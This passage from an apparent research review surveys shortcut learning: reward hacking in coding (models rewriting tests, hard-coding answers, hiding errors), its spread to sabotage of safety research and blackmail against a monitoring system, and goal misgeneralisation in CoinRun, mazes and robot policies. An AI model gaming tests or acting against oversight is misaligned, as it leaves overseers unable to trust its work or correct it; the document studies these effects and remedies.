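Only the online grading was tested in runs with and without it. With grading, the smaller model's success rate on coding tasks kept rising until step 52, while the number of turns stayed roughly stable. Without it, rollouts grew until many reached the length limit. Separate audits found that the policy trained without grading increasingly hid errors and changed settings to satisfy the tests. But the grader also ranked passing solutions by quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of denying reward for leaked solutions.

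### Shortcut demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Added examples can also introduce a shortcut. Khalifa and colleagues showed this with a number puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It earns the reward if the test passes, which it can achieve by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test. A hidden check against the original puzzle shows which of these it did.

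The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as developers often do. About 1.2% of these, roughly 190, were shortcuts that o4-mini had taken when it couldn't find a solution.

Without any demonstrations, two of eight models learned to take shortcuts during GRPO. After imitating the demonstrations, several others also learned to take shortcuts, although they took almost none at first. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up taking shortcuts in 96.3% of its responses. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

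A small share of demonstrations can matter this much because GRPO can amplify a rare shortcut. If a policy takes the shortcut in 1.2% of rollouts, a training step with 32 puzzles and eight attempts at each contains about three rollouts that use it. o4-mini's shortcuts came from puzzles it couldn't solve, so the policy is also likely to use them on puzzles where attempts without the shortcut fail, and GRPO reinforces them most on those puzzles.

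Khalifa and colleagues then fixed the number of demonstrations at 2,000 and varied the share of shortcuts among them. The table shows roughly where each model's share of shortcuts levelled off during reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% of demonstrations | 10% or 20% of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.19 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.40 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.8 | 0.8 |

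For the Llama model, a larger share of shortcut demonstrations made the shortcut appear sooner but did not raise its final rate. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share matters, not the amount of data. The experiment rules out the total number of demonstrations as the cause, but the number of shortcut demonstrations rose with their share, from 100 to 200 to 400, so either could explain the result. Varying the total while keeping 100 shortcut demonstrations would separate their effects.

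The fixed-size experiment also lacks a condition with no shortcuts. That matters for Qwen2.5-3B, which reached a rate of about 60% without any demonstrations in the earlier experiment. After training on demonstrations that included 5% shortcuts, its rate was 19%, which suggests that the honest demonstrations lowered it, perhaps by making the model better at the puzzle.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing every shortcut from the original demonstrations kept the shortcut rate near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy tested. Instructions not to modify the test also suppressed the shortcut, but correct solutions fell to about 40% with the milder wording and to zero with the stricter wording.

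The model also exploited tests in other programming tasks. After both stages of training, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing HumanEval solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%. The model had almost always rewritten the test in the number puzzle, but on HumanEval it hard-coded answers, so it had apparently learned something more general than a single exploit.

### Effects beyond coding

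In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to take shortcuts in coding, in training environments like those it uses for its own models, also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model could pass these tests by ending the program early or hard-coding the expected answers, and a hint in the prompt described both exploits.

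They scored each model on a range of simulated situations, including one where it could blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. Misbehaviour scores rose as the model learned to take shortcuts, ending between 0.25 and 0.36 across the five runs. When the training prompt described the shortcuts as acceptable in this case, the model still learned them, but its score stayed close to that of models that hadn't learned them. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts with the models they tested.

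Jose and Stastny also tried to get the same effect by adding data. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 generated documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model's responses then described reward hacking more favourably, but the model learned the shortcuts faster and misbehaved more, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55.

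Training in a version of the environment without the exploits did not increase misbehaviour, but this is only limited support for repairing environments. If that version kept the incorrect tests, honest solutions would rarely have earned a reward, and the model would have had little to learn from.

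## Games and robots: following position or habit instead of the goal

Shortcuts are easier to study in games and robotics than in coding, because a program can move the goal and leave everything else in place. An observer can then see whether the agent follows the goal or keeps to its old route. In the best-known case, the game CoinRun, agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

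### CoinRun: moving the coin

A CoinRun agent starts at the left of a computer-generated level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with widely varying layouts. This variety didn't prevent the shortcut of heading for the right-hand wall instead of the coin, because the coin was always next to that wall.

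Success rates can hide such a shortcut, because an agent running to the right touches many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of levels, while a simple script that always moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.5%. They think the trained agent's small lead may come only from avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

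Langosco and colleagues also replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so its policy had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. Its value network gave the highest estimates of future reward just before the wall, so the policy and the value network had learned different substitutes for the coin.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. This fits the mixing threshold, which is zero here because running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward on ordinary levels. The incentive to seek the coin was still small at a 2% share, because running right loses only about 0.8% of the available reward if it misses about 41% of the moved coins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test.

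Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs per condition. They changed how far the coin could be from the end of the level, rather than the share of altered levels. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, including at positions that never appeared in training.

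A little variation does not always prevent an agent from learning a shortcut. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, possibly because a mouse that heads for the corner is close to the cheese and loses little by starting its search there.

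Training can also lack variation over time. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them, and in longer tests they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, because the agents then also practised the stage without monsters. Shah and colleagues caution that designers can't anticipate every kind of variation that will matter.

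### Giving rare levels more practice

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find the useful levels without knowing the shortcut in advance. Their method uses regret, the difference between the best possible expected reward on a level and what the current policy earns there:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

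Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\theta$ the level and $V$ the expected reward. A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so training on the levels with the highest regret gives the mouse more practice with moved cheese. An impossible level also has zero regret, because no policy could do better. Choosing levels by regret therefore avoids wasting practice on impossible levels, which choosing the levels with the lowest scores would do.

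Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results for rewards between 0 and 1. First, a policy trained on a fixed mixture of levels can pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still get within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward, if the levels that distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one make up a share of $\varepsilon$ or less. With a tolerance of 0.01, for example, a 1% share does not rule out such a policy. Second, a minimax regret policy, whose worst regret on any mixture is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward on every mixture of levels. The first result shows that the wrong goal can survive training, but not that it will. The second assumes that training can find the worst levels.

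They tested both approaches in three maze games. The last column shows roughly how large the share of distinguishing levels was when ordinary training began to produce the intended behaviour.

| Game | Usual levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
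| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

With cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The strongest version, which also edited levels to create similar ones, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. But it calculated the best possible score for each level exactly, which is feasible for a small maze but rarely elsewhere.

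The practical version estimates the best possible score from the highest score the agent has reached on the level. In the game with keys and chests, the agent seldom did well on the distinguishing levels by chance, so the method underestimated the agent's regret there. With these estimates, the version that edited levels did worse than ordinary training. The methods also can't select a kind of level that never appears, unless the edits can create it.

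A language-model agent trained with GRPO would face the same difficulty. A designer could estimate regret on a task as the best reward in the group minus the average. With one success in eight rollouts, the estimate is 0.875, and the agent would practice the task more. If every rollout fails because it takes the shortcut, the estimate is zero, the same as for an impossible task. The method also depends on an accurate reward for the rare tasks, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume. If the verifier accepts the shortcut on those tasks, the estimated regret will be zero.

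### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Most of these models learn by imitating demonstrations, not from reward. This training never compares good and bad attempts, so a shortcut that predicts what the demonstrator did persists.

If the scene nearly always reveals the task, the model can predict the action without reading the instruction. *APT* (2026) expresses this as a bound:

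$$0 \le H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

where $a$ is the action, $v$ the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $H$ the remaining uncertainty. Suppose there are two tasks and the image identifies the right one with 99% certainty. The uncertainty about the instruction is then 0.08 bits, so reading it can improve the prediction by at most that much. *APT* argues that training tends towards the simpler policy that uses only the image. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports the result: given an empty instruction or one for a different task, these models still carry out the task they learned for that scene.

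Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace the problem to how developers assemble robot data. The widely used Open X-Embodiment collection has more than a million recordings, but it combines many smaller datasets, each with its own scenes, camera positions and tasks. In a simulated test, three models trained on it picked up a can of Coke when told to put a spoon on a towel.

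For two datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, Xing and colleagues measure how strongly viewpoint and task are linked, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

$$\frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each dataset, $C$ is 0 and the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, $C$ is 8 and the link falls to a third. The viewpoint still shows which four tasks are possible, however. To remove that clue, the datasets have to share tasks or viewpoints.

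Adding variety can strengthen a shortcut. In one simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. One model's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position, and tested it with the positions swapped. One remedy added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. Another used an image generator to show each original demonstration from the other position. In the table, the shortcut score is a human rating of how much the robot followed the camera position instead of the instruction.

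| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one viewpoint each | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With a third object from both viewpoints | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| With generated viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object helped even though the robot never saw the original tasks from swapped positions. Once each viewpoint appeared with two tasks, the robot needed the instruction to tell the tasks apart. The comparison did not include a control with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original kind, so some of the gain could come from having more data.

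The choice of model also affects whether a policy takes the shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulated viewpoint experiment with more models. Trained on the same demonstrations, the small model SmolVLA never took the shortcut, while some larger models often did. Replacing the vision-language model inside SmolVLA generally made the results worse, and a replacement that did better on general tests was still prone to the shortcut.

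Gerigk and colleagues propose changing the training loss instead of the data. They train a small classifier to predict the task from the image features, while training the features to make that prediction fail. The instruction then indicates the task more reliably than the image features do. In their tests, this often eliminated the shortcut.

### Rewording the instruction

A robot model can also depend too heavily on the exact words of an instruction. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. Each published version of OpenVLA for the LIBERO simulation benchmark learned from only ten instructions, one per task. On the benchmark's spatial tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of trials with the original instructions and 47.6% with a paraphrase.

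They trained the model further on its own demonstrations, replacing the instructions with 210 paraphrases and leaving the actions unchanged. They also trained a control for the same number of additional steps on the same demonstrations, with the original instructions. The table gives success rates in percent over 250 trials.

| Model | Original instruction | Paraphrase | Paraphrase withheld from training |
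|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Matched control | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |

Before further training, rewording the instruction lowered success by 38.0 points. After training on paraphrases, rewording raised success by 2.0 points, while in the control, which was trained further without paraphrases, it lowered success by 32.0. The extra training steps therefore explain very little of the improvement. In a second pair of training runs, rewording lowered success by 2.0 points with paraphrases and by 36.8 without. Success on the original instructions fell slightly, by a similar amount with and without paraphrases, so the paraphrases probably didn't cause the drop.

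The model could have learned to handle reworded instructions by ignoring them. To check, Li and colleagues gave it the instruction for a different task in the same scene. It completed the scene's original task in only 2.8% of trials, compared with 2.4% before the further training, so it still depended on the instruction. The check matters because some models do well on LIBERO while ignoring the instruction. On another set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT, a newer version of the model, retrieved the original task's object in 96% of trials even when the instruction named a different one.

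Combining paraphrases when the robot acts worked less well than training on them. Li and colleagues gave the original model three paraphrases of the instruction and executed whichever of the three resulting actions was closest to the other two, but the robot succeeded only 53.2% of the time. All three paraphrases were unfamiliar to the model, so combining them didn't recover the behavior it had learned for the original wording.

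These experiments took place entirely in simulation, and language models wrote all the paraphrases. One of the researchers judged that about a third of the paraphrases changed the task, although excluding those didn't materially change the measured losses. The training results show that the model can learn to accept new wording for familiar tasks, but not that it can follow instructions for new tasks.

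### More demonstrations or different ones

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) directly compared adding more demonstrations with changing them. The robot had to place a named object in a named container. It had three bad habits: reaching for whatever object was near its wrist camera, performing the action it had learned for a noun even when the verb changed, and lifting its gripper after closing it on nothing.

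PerturBot alters the training data differently for each habit. It inserts distracting objects into the wrist camera's view, away from the path of the grasp, so the demonstrated movement remains correct. It also adds detailed descriptions of the object and the action, and recordings of random movements and failed attempts, labeled with what the robot actually did.

Because a robot can succeed by habit, Liu and colleagues also measured how much it relied on the evidence. They made some edits to the input that should leave the action unchanged, such as adding a distractor, and others that should change it, such as naming another object. If $R$ is the size of the response to irrelevant edits and $S$ the share of the required change that the policy makes, the score is

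$$\frac{2S(1 - R)}{S + (1 - R)}$$

A policy that ignores the input has $R = 0$ but also $S = 0$, so it scores zero. A policy with $R = 0.2$ and $S = 0.5$ scores 0.62. The table gives success rates and average evidence scores. Every condition used the same number of training steps.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary: success | Ordinary: evidence score | PerturBot: success | PerturBot: evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
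| 125 | 30% | 0.21 | 48% | 0.36 |
| 250 | 36% | 0.23 | 66% | 0.47 |
| 500 | 42% | 0.24 | 84% | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 48% | 0.25 | 96% | 0.66 |

More ordinary demonstrations made the robot better at the task but hardly changed its habits. Each doubling raised success by 6.0 points, compared with 16.2 points when PerturBot altered the data. Over the whole range, the evidence score rose by 0.04 with ordinary demonstrations and by 0.30 with PerturBot. With 1,000 ordinary demonstrations, the robot still lifted an empty gripper in 80% of the trials that tested for it, compared with 18% with PerturBot.

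PerturBot with 125 demonstrations matched ordinary training with 1,000, but this comparison overstates how much data PerturBot saves, because it also used the random and failed recordings. The evidence score may favour PerturBot, since the distractors and empty grasps in the test resemble its training data. This problem doesn't affect the success rates, and the gap between the two methods at 1,000 demonstrations is too large to attribute to the choice of 50 test layouts.

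Adding distractors to the picture improved success only when Liu and colleagues kept them out of the path of the grasp. Success was 52% with the path clear, 40% when the same distractors could appear anywhere, including in the path, and 42% with no distractors. A distractor in the path makes the recorded movement wrong, so optimality invariance no longer holds. Removing the wrist camera made the robot reach for the distractor less often, but it then chose the object named in the instruction only 48% of the time, compared with 90% for PerturBot.

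### From robots and games to language-model agents

The game experiments are closer to the training of language-model agents, because their agents also learn by reward from their own attempts. They support the idea that a small share of well-chosen tasks can break a link that thousands of varied tasks leave intact. The specific shares don't apply to language-model agents, because running right never earned more than seeking the coin on ordinary levels. A language-model agent's shortcut often earns more than the intended behaviour while the agent is unskilled. The share needed also varies between models, as the experiments with unanswerable questions showed.

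The robot experiments are better controlled, but they use imitation, which lacks the feedback loop of reward training and supplies the right action for every added example. PerturBot's gain of 16.2 points per doubling therefore can't be used to predict the effect of altered tasks under GRPO, where the agent has to find the right behaviour itself.

The method of comparison does carry over to language-model agents. Researchers could train two copies of an agent with the same number of rollouts, adding ordinary tasks to one copy's training and altered tasks to the other's. They could then change the evidence in new tasks, both in ways that should affect the answer and in ways that shouldn't. If both copies succeeded equally often but only the one trained with altered tasks responded correctly to the changes, those tasks would have weakened a shortcut that the success rate couldn't reveal.
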